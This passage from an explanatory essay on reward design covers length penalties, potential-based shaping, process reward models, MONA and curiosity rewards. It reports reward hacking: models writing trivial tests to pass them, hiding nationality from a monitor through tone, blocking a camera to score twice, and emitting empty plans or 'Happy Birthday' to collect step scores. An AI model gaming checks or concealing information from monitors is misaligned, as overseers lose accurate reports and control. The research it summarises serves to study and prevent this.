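On maths problems, the average length was within about 3% of the length requested. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the error was 20–40%. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length instructions, and L1-Max matched that model, often with up to half as many tokens as L1-Exact. However, both L1 and the comparison model were trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, while the original model could write 24,000. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with a higher limit would bring L1 level with the original model or even put it ahead, but they didn't test this. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens,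 L1 scored 20–25 points higher than an earlier method that cuts off the reasoning or forces it to continue.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model with both rewards, first for about 300 steps with the exact target and then for about 100 with the upper limit. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A user who can set a token budget no longer depends on the trainer's guess about what a correct answer is worth. If tokens become cheaper, he can ask for more. But he has to guess how many his question needs, and the model may be better able to judge that once it has started working.

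### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A thousand tokens cost the same to generate on a hard question as on an easy one, so if a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens is right for one, it is right for the other. Under that fixed penalty, an ideal learner would still use more tokens on hard questions because they raise its accuracy there. Penalties that vary with difficulty therefore make sense mainly as corrections for imperfect training.

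*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind. It applies only when an answer comes close to the maximum length, and for correct answers its strength is proportional to s^γ, where s is the share of attempts at the question that succeed. With γ = 1, a correct answer to a question that the model solves 20% of the time gets a fifth of the full penalty. Wrong answers get a fixed penalty, and any answer that reaches the maximum without finishing gets the full penalty, so that the model doesn't learn to use up the available length.

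The hardest questions may not be the right ones to protect from a length penalty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares answers of different lengths from three Qwen3 models, grouping questions by how often the model solves them. On questions with a success rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. This suggests that the penalty should be weakest on questions of middling difficulty. But the models already tended to write answers of these lengths, and a hard question might need far more tokens than any of those answers contained. The paper also warns that rewards for length, in either direction, can produce unexpected behaviour late in training.

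The timing of the penalty also matters. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) penalises a correct answer only once accuracy is improving steadily, and only if the answer is much longer than the shortest correct one. On maths problems, this shortened answers during training by 33% without a loss of performance. On logic problems, it shortened them by 40%, and performance rose by 14 points.

Lee and colleagues adjust the penalty continuously. They give a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, and measure brevity against a budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a fixed minimum. They raise the bonus's weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and cut it by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points. After 1,200 steps, their model used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than before training, and its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.4%. On the hardest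 fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell by almost 4 points. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 30% to 36.7%, which is only two more of the test's 30 problems. All of these results come from one small model.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* uses a training reward based on the model's own probabilities. The reward, adapted from the value of a computation, is the increase in the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer after reasoning, minus a length penalty. The training procedure compares several pieces of reasoning on the same question, so the probability before reasoning cancels out, and it keeps those that combine a high probability for the correct answer with few tokens. The model can't raise this reward by becoming confident in a wrong answer, because the correct answer comes from the dataset. Two Llama models trained this way wrote 23% and 32% fewer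 tokens than models trained only on reasoning that had led to correct answers, and their average accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher.

### What happens to the written reasoning

People also read a model's reasoning to check how it reached an answer. If a length penalty made the reasoning harder to follow, that would be a loss that the token count doesn't measure.

There is little direct evidence about how length penalties affect the readability of reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports experiments that trained small models on maths problems while varying the length budget, the randomness with which the model picks each token, and the penalty or reward for drifting away from the original model. Several of the resulting models were highly accurate but put nonsensical tokens in their reasoning, especially when randomness was high, so the result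 does not show that length budgets were the cause.

A related concern is faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects what actually led to the answer. According to *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, Arora and Zanette claim that length penalties reduce it. The post says that the test of faithfulness could be better, and that the claim rests on two small models and doesn't control for length. Controlling for length seems important, since a shorter text has less room to mention everything that influenced the answer. Earlier research by Anthropic had found that shorter reasoning tended to be more faithful, which led to the opposite hypothesis, that a penalty might help. The post replies that a correlation among the answers a model already gives is weak evidence about how a length penalty would change the model.

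### Computing energy and solar energy

Token prices are hard to set because tokens and correct answers have no common unit. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, describe a case where the unit is the same. An agent turns a solar panel to follow the sun, and its purpose is to send as much energy as possible to the grid. Its own computer uses some of that energy. Its reward at each step is

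r = energy gathered − energy used for computing

Suppose that calculating a better angle for the solar panel uses 2 watt-hours and the new angle gathers 5 more. The agent gains 3 watt-hours by doing the calculation. If clouds reduce the benefit to 1 watt-hour, it loses 1 and should leave the panel alone. The penalty for computing is the measured energy use, so nobody has to choose its size, and it falls if someone installs a more efficient computer. The designer only has to check where the meter is. If it measures the energy that reaches the grid after the computer has drawn its power, subtracting the computer's use again would count it twice.

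Orenstein and colleagues tested the idea on Atari video games instead of building the solar panel. They started with a standard learning agent called DQN, which makes 12 decisions per second. Their version, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make as few as 1.5 decisions per second. It loses a fixed number of points for each decision, but none for repeating an action.

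After the same number of decisions in training, Compute DQN scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games. The largest gain was 487% and the largest loss was 30%. On average it made 3.6 decisions per second, less than a third as many as DQN. Because its decisions lasted longer, it also saw more of each game during training. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains the higher scores, since it didn't consistently gain most in the games where it decided least often. Repeating actions may also have helped it explore.

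The agent made decisions more often when they were more useful. In Pong, it usually made more of them just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer once the ball was on its way back. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it halved its rate of decisions early in training, when it played too badly for them to be worth the penalty, and raised the rate again as it improved. When Orenstein and colleagues increased the penalty on decisions, the agent made fewer of them in all three games they examined closely. Its score barely changed in Pong but fell in Breakout and in the third game, Asterix.

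These experiments show that an agent can learn to respond sensibly to a penalty, but the designers chose the size of the penalty. There is no standard way to convert video game points into electricity, so Orenstein and colleagues set the penalty for each game at the average number of points that a fully trained DQN earned per decision. An agent that played exactly like DQN would therefore score about zero. They say that in a real application it would be more natural to base the penalty on the actual trade-off between the agent's goals and the computing resources it uses.

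## Rewarding steps towards a goal

Designers reward agents for progress as well as penalizing them for computation. An agent that gets a reward only when it reaches its goal may explore for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds a bonus for steps that seem to lead there, a practice called reward shaping. The bonus puts an instrumental value into the reward, like the 0.2 for giving penicillin. An agent may be able to collect the bonus repeatedly.

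### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

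Suppose the agent gets 1 for each approach and 0 for each retreat. A lap contains one of each, so the agent earns 1 per lap and can keep circling forever. If it doesn't discount later rewards, enough laps are worth more than any reward for reaching the goal. Circling does earn the most under this reward, so the agent isn't mistaken about the world.

Other bonuses for progress can lead to the same behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went round in circles and never finished the race.

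### A bonus that cancels

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, published a form of bonus that never pays for going in circles. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which gives each situation a number. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

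where γ is the discount factor. In effect, the agent collects the potential of each situation when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus never changes which policy, or way of choosing actions, is best.

To see why, take a path through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the bonuses along it add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

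The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. On a path of T steps, the bonuses add up to γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the path never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within bounds. If the path ends, the designer must give the final state a potential of 0, which makes the first term 0. In both cases the bonuses total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The long-run value of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best, and a policy that was 3 points worse is still 3 points worse.

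In the bicycle example, a place far from the goal could have a potential of 0 and a place near it a potential of 1.

| Bonus | Discount factor | Riding to the near place | Riding back | Value of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each approach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |

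In the last row, the designer charged for retreats but left γ out of the bonus, so circling pays again, though less than before.

A designer could also repair the penicillin bonus this way. The brother would get 0.2 for giving the drug and lose 0.2 when he learned whether his sister had survived. The bonus would add nothing to the total, and he would stop giving the drug as soon as the evidence was against it.

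*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a bonus for a milestone only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which path the agent prefers. For example, a bonus of 5 for passing a landmark outweighs the 3 in reward that the agent loses by taking a detour to reach it. Bonuses at every step can do more damage, because they may lead the agent to put off finishing the task.

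Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any change to the reward that doesn't have this form makes a worse policy score best in some environment. The idea is easiest to follow with γ = 1. If a bonus isn't a difference of potentials, there are two situations, s and s′, such that going straight from s to the end earns a different total bonus from going through s′. Suppose the direct route earns a bonus of 2 and the route through s′ earns 5. If an environment offers only these two routes, and the real reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the other, the agent scores the direct route at 3 and the other at 5, so it takes the worse one.

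Other bonuses can also be harmless in some environments. A cyclist on a one-way street with no turnings can't ride in circles, so a bonus for each move towards the goal would do no harm there. A designer who knows the environment can therefore choose from more bonuses, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. The potential form is for designers who don't know the environment well enough to rule out loops and detours, which is common when they need a learning agent.

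### Learning speed

The theorem concerns which policy is best and does not cover how soon a learner will find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with Φ as its value estimates. The proof applies when the learner stores a separate estimate for each situation. In that case the potential acts as a first guess, which helps the learner if it is good and has to be corrected if it is bad.

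Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a place worth 10, and turning right leads to a place worth 8. The potential correctly assigns 10 to the left place but assigns 30 to the right one. If the learner always goes where its estimate is higher and corrects a tenth of its error on each visit, it will turn right 23 times before it switches to turning left. Turning left is the best policy throughout, but if training stops after 20 visits, the learner will still be turning right.

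Even adding the same constant to every potential can affect learning. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to all of them lowers every bonus by 1, which may make the steps the learner has tried look worse than those it hasn't. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the ordinary rewards, and that adding a constant can make shaping more effective. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot. Potentials barely sped up learning there, but they made the results much less sensitive to how large the designer made the bonuses.

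### The agent's own estimate as the potential

The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which each move gave a reward of −1 and succeeded about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of long-run value. Klassen remarks that if the potential were exactly the long-run value under the best policy, the best possible score with the bonus would be 0 everywhere. The agent could then recognise a good action from its immediate reward, because every mistake would immediately score below 0.

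Nobody has the exact values before training, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current value estimate, V̂. The reward becomes

r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

which is also the agent's prediction error, the amount by which a step turned out better than it expected. This objective is self-referential, but if V̂ stays fixed, the agent has nothing to gain from its mistakes. Suppose it believes that a dead-end street is worth 50 when it is worth nothing, and γ is 1. It gets 50 for entering the street and loses 50 when it leaves. If the ride ends in the street, it loses the 50 then, because the end has a potential of 0. The businesswoman who enjoyed her own optimism could keep the pleasure, but this agent has to pay it back.

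Estimates change during learning, though, and the terms cancel only if leaving a place subtracts exactly what the agent received for entering it. Suppose the agent enters the street when its estimate is 50, and lowers the estimate to 20 while it is there. If leaving subtracts only 20, the agent keeps 30, and it could gain reward by looking for places whose estimates it will later lower. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the 50 that the agent received on arrival. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that the guarantees for changing potentials require this sort of structure and don't cover bonuses that vary arbitrarily.

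### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A language model that gets a reward only for its final answer learns little about which parts of a long solution were good. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. Developers often use one to choose the best of several finished solutions, and they usually rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The standard method in reinforcement learning instead adds up the scores of all the steps.

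Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up the scores of the steps made training collapse. Their paper includes a nine-step solution that a model wrote during training. The first three steps plan the work, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The scores of all nine steps add up to 2.54, but those of the three planning steps add up to 2.71, so the model would have scored higher if it had stopped after the plan. More planning steps would have raised the total further. Models trained on the sum learned to write plans without solving the problem.

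Cheng and colleagues changed the objective to the lowest score of any step. The plan then scores 0.75, and adding steps cannot raise that. In practice, they use a weighted sum that gives most of the weight to low scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on five sets of maths problems.

| Reward in training | Average score on the five tests |
|---|---|
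| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correct final answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The paper's five scores for the lowest-step reward average 48.3%, the same as for training on final answers, so the 49.3% seems to be a mistake. Nearly all of the combined reward's advantage comes from one test, AMC23, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, all three average between 45% and 46%. The combined reward also did best with two other models, by 2 to 3 points. The clearest benefit of step scores was speed, since models trained on the lowest score needed only about 30% as many training steps as models trained on final answers to reach the same accuracy.

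Taking the minimum only delayed the exploitation. After 270 training steps, the model trained without checked answers began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it rates each step without information about whether more steps follow. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a polite remark contains no bad step. Adding checked answers did prevent it. But in another run, which combined checked answers with doubled step scores, the model started writing long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five training steps.

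Potentials offer a different way to handle the plan that never leads to a solution. Let Φ be the estimated chance that the model will reach the right answer from its current position. Suppose Φ is 0.4 when the model has only the question and 0.6 after it writes the plan, with γ = 1. The plan earns 0.2. When the response ends, Φ drops to 0, so the model loses 0.6. It also gets 1 if its answer is correct. A correct response therefore scores 0.6 in total, and a wrong or missing answer scores −0.4. Both totals are 0.4 lower than they would be without the potential, however many plans the model writes.

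*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the conditions for using such bonuses when a model acts over several turns. The potential can depend on everything that has happened so far, but the discount in the bonus must match the discount on the rewards, and the potential must be 0 at the end. Recent methods do not always meet these conditions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines each step's bonus as the change in a model's score for the reasoning so far, starting from 0 for the bare question. The intermediate scores cancel when the bonuses are added up, so only the finished response needs to be scored. But the potential at the end is that response's score rather than 0, so the cancellation alone can't guarantee that the best response remains the best.

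*SHAPE* (2026) departs from the conditions to penalize the length of reasoning that makes no progress. It uses a discount that depends on the length of the reasoning. If the potential stays at 0.5 during a long step and the discount for that step is 0.9, the step earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. These small penalties don't cancel unless the rewards have the same discount.

Another approach makes the step rewards depend on the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code in which the reward for the reasoning depends on what happens when the code runs. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every term a designer adds to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. For example, a model may learn to insert the transition words of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully.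 A potential that cancels can't reward this over a whole response, but it can still mislead a model whose training stops early, as it misled the learner at the junction.

### An overseer's forecast in the reward

A potential leaves the agent free to pursue whatever earns the most reward over the whole task. That is a drawback if the reward itself is wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that limits how far ahead the agent optimises. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest

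r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a program or another model. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the present choice.

An agent with a potential-based bonus could receive almost the same number at each step as a MONA agent. If the potential Φ is the overseer's forecast and γ is 1, the bonus is the forecast for the next situation minus the forecast for the present one. The subtraction doesn't affect the immediate choice, because the present situation is the same whatever the agent does. But over the whole task, the forecast added at one step is subtracted at the next, so it has no effect on which policy is best for an agent that optimises over the whole task. A MONA agent looks only one step ahead and ignores the later subtraction, so the forecast affects what it does.

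Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. They define an agent as having an incentive to control anything that its action can affect and that can in turn affect what it is maximising. An ordinary agent so defined has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present situation, its immediate reward and the forecast. A MONA agent may still try to impress the overseer, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step.

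Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a small reward if its tests were correct, even if they covered very little, and a larger one if its code passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

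In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the new text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher, whose loan it was supposed to approve, favourably, but raised doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced its score. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change had no effect on it.

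In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

The third setting is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The task should end after one box, but it ends only when the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the intended route scores 0.90 and the trick scores 1.70. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between ordinary training and MONA from the published code and data. Ordinary training led to the trick in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with a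 perfect forecast never did.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast equals the long-run value under the best policy, MONA finds a best policy. If it equals the long-run value of following some expert, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Forecasts outside a toy grid won't be perfect, and their errors directly affect the agent's choices. If the forecast is never more than 0.1 too high or too low, one choice can lose up to 0.2, and a ten-step task can lose up to 2. At the junction, a MONA agent whose overseer values the left at 10 and the right at 30 would turn right every time. The learner with the potential corrected its mistake after 23 visits, but the MONA agent will keep turning right, however much experience it gets, unless the overseer's forecast changes.

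*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which replaced the perfect forecast with a learned one, suggests how large the loss can be. In small pilot runs, the best version never used the trick, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the perfect forecast. Farquhar and colleagues had found that when they added random errors to the forecast, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with large errors, there was a distance long enough for the task and too short for the trick, but they could identify it only because they knew what the trick was.

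An overseer could try to improve the forecasts by watching what happens after each action, but this can bring the hacking back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, which read each summary and finished the task. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer judge whether an action seems useful without seeing its results. In the most cautious version, the overseer approves only actions that would help them complete the task personally. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task and uses the final reward as the forecast recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

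This restriction also rules out good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low forecast. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as code that detects which test is running and prints the expected answer. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

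## Prediction error as the thing to be maximised or minimised

A designer can reward useful steps only if someone knows roughly which steps are useful. In an unfamiliar maze or a new video game, nobody may know, so the agent has to explore. One way to make it explore is to have it predict what it will see next and reward it more for larger prediction errors. According to a well-known theory of the brain, living things do the opposite and keep their prediction errors as small as possible. A more recent proposal rewards the agent for results that exceed its own forecast of value.

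### Curiosity as a reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this kind of reward alone. A network called the forward model takes the current screen and the agent's action, and predicts a compressed description of the next screen. The agent's reward is

reward = ‖ predicted description − actual description ‖²

The prediction error here is a version of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Training makes the model more accurate and also makes the agent seek out places where the model still fails. The agent therefore stops getting reward from a place once the model has learned to predict what happens there.

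Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without telling the agents the score or when a game had ended. The curious agents still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the method used to compress the screen. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks bricks out. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent tries to stay alive. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

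Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use new things to see to draw players forward, so actions that satisfy curiosity often raise the score too. Curiosity also helped when a real reward was hard to find. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, an agent trained only on that reward never reached it, while agents that also received the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

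### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error causes trouble when something is permanently unpredictable. If the next observation is random, even a perfect model will keep making errors, and its average surprisal equals the entropy of the observation, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. Suppose an agent has learned a maze perfectly, except that one room has a television that switches to one of 30 channels at random whenever the agent presses the remote control. Walking through the maze now gives a reward of 0, while each press gives a reward of ln 30, or about 3.4, even after a million presses.

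Burda and colleagues put such a television into their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. They hadn't seen the problem in the ordinary games, but they warn that it can also arise in environments that aren't random. A forward model that is too simple, or that lacks relevant information, will keep making errors that a better model could learn to avoid, and the agent is rewarded for these errors just as it is for errors caused by real noise.

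The same thing happened in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), where agents in a T-shaped maze did significantly worse once some of the walls changed at random. Some of the agents rewarded for prediction error just went round in circles looking at the walls.

A program can compute prediction error at every step, so maximising it is a well-defined objective. However, the agent gains from errors even when no one can learn from them. Exploration is valuable as a means to better predictions and decisions, and watching a television that shows random noise improves neither.

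### Paying for improvement

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991, and in the same year he made the first proposal for solving this difficulty, which was to reward errors that shrink over time.

Suppose the television always gives a prediction error of 1, while the error in a new corridor starts at 4 and halves with each visit. An agent rewarded for error gets 4, 2 and 1 from its first three visits to the corridor. Further visits would give it less than the television does, so it then watches television forever. An agent rewarded for reducing its error gets nothing from the television. It gets 2, then 1, then 0.5 from the corridor, and the total can never exceed its initial error of 4. If a rise in error is penalised as much as an equal fall is rewarded, the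 agent can't increase its total reward by forgetting the corridor and learning it again.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests several curiosity rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always behave the same way, and the other half show 200 new random bits at every visit, so even the best possible prediction for them has an error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps with one of Schmidhuber's two rewards, presumably the one for raw error, the model's average error on the learnable half was 7.11, about the same as the lowest possible error on the random half. With the other reward, it was 2.94.

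Improvement is harder to measure than error because individual errors fluctuate. Suppose the agent's error in predicting the television is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. If the designer rewards each fall in error and ignores each rise, the agent receives 0.4 on one step in four, so watching television yields an average reward of 0.1 per step. Penalising the rises removes this reward, but the agent then has to find a small trend in noisy data. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) tested a reward for falling error on a learner that chose which of several signals to observe. In one experiment, the learner chose all the signals equally often throughout, and in another, no setting of the averaging periods produced the expected behaviour.

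Another approach is to reward changes in the agent's beliefs about what produces its observations. A random picture gives the agent no information about the maze, so it yields little reward, even if the agent predicted it badly. In the T-maze experiments, agents with this kind of reward did no worse when the walls changed at random.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) uses the cancelling bonus from reward shaping, with the prediction error as the potential. The agent gains when it turns to the television and the error rises, and loses that gain when it looks away. If it never looks away, discounting cancels the gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 1 in front of the television and 0.2 elsewhere, turning to the television earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and every further step there loses 0.1. The discounted loss from watching forever is 0.9, so the total is −0.2, the same as for never turning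 to the television. This protects an agent that has another reward to pursue. An agent with no other reward would find every course of action equally good, so this bonus couldn't have replaced the one that taught Burda and colleagues' agents to play games without a score.

### The dark room

According to the free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things perceive, learn and act to keep a quantity called free energy low. (This is different from the free energy that Ortega and colleagues used for the cost of thinking.) Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal under the organism's own model of the world. An animal that keeps its surprisal low stays within the range of temperatures, blood sugar levels and places in which animals of its kind can survive.

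The obvious objection is that an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise would find a dark, empty room, the least surprising place, and stay there, which animals don't do. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

Friston replies that the objection confuses H(s), the variability of the sensory signals themselves, with H(s | m), the average surprise of those signals to an agent with model m. A dark room minimises H(s), but an agent whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find darkness surprising and leave.

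Suppose a woman's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among 20 ordinary scenes. A cave animal's model gives darkness 0.9 and divides the rest in the same way.

| | Surprise at darkness | Surprise at an ordinary scene |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Cave animal | 0.1 | 5.3 |

The woman will leave the dark room and the cave animal will stay. Friston notes that such animals do exist.

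*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room objection a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated it in a book, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives him the same answer, that surprise always depends on a particular model.

The answer works only if the woman still expects a bright world after living in a dark one. Suppose her probabilities come from counting days, and she has seen one dark day in a hundred. If someone then locks her in the dark for thirty days, her count rises to 31 dark days in 130. Her surprise at darkness falls to 1.4, and her surprise at any one ordinary scene rises to 3.3, so an agent that only minimised surprise would stay inside when the door opened.

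*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the aversion to low blood sugar as an example of a prior belief built in by natural selection. Someone who hasn't eaten for three days has strong evidence that he will be hungry tomorrow. If his expectation of being well fed followed that evidence, hunger would stop surprising him and he would have no reason to look for food. So the expectation has to persist despite the evidence, at least within one lifetime. Friston says that prior beliefs can be revised, but he relies on evolution to supply the ones that define what is surprising.

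In the penicillin example, new evidence changed the brother's probabilities but not his utility function. By that standard, an expectation that stays the same whatever the evidence counts as part of the utility function. The reply to the dark-room objection therefore assumes that the agent's model already contains its preferences, expressed as probabilities.

### Preferences in the form of probabilities

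Engineers who build agents on this theory, which they call active inference, make the assumption openly. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), on adapting a language model's replies to its user, begins with a formula for how surprising an observation is under the agent's model. To choose actions, it replaces the model's probability of the next observation with a distribution that describes the agent's preferred outcomes, and it calls this substitution "the central modeling step of active inference".

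*JAXbounce* (2026) shows the result in a game like Pong. One of the agent's observations is a signal that the ball has hit the paddle. The preference distribution P^c is a bell curve centred on the value 1 for that signal, with variance σ². Leaving out a further term for gathering information, the agent picks the plan with the lowest

G(plan) = −E[ log P^c(o) ]

where o is an observation and the average runs over what the agent predicts the plan will lead to. Minimising this is the same as maximising the expected value of log P^c(o). So this is expected utility theory with log P^c as the utility function. With σ² = 0.5, a miss has a utility 1 lower than a hit, and with σ² = 0.05 it is 10 lower. The choice of σ² makes no difference to which plan wins until the score also has an information term to weigh against it.

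The agent now has two sets of probabilities, one for what it predicts and one for what it prefers, and only the first has to fit the evidence. An empty court on which nothing ever happens is perfectly predictable but scores badly because it doesn't match the agent's preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. Without preferences, the best an agent can do is fit its surroundings well.

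*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) argues that writers who describe the brain as a predictor have conflated two theories. In one, agents make optimistic predictions about what they will observe and then act to make them true. In the other, they score plans by how well the results would match their preferences. Only the first theory requires agents to be wrong about the world in order to act, so a hungry man has to predict, against the evidence, that he will soon be full. Under the second, he can believe that he is in one state and want to be in another, as David Hume thought people do.

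The reply to the dark-room objection makes surprise minimisation less useful for explaining behaviour. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise and all see a pink blob in the corner of the picture. One expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another finds plain colour improbable and wanders about until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room. A third knows about football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Whatever a robot does, some set of prior expectations makes it the least surprising thing to do. Tversky made the same complaint about an unrestricted cost of gambling.

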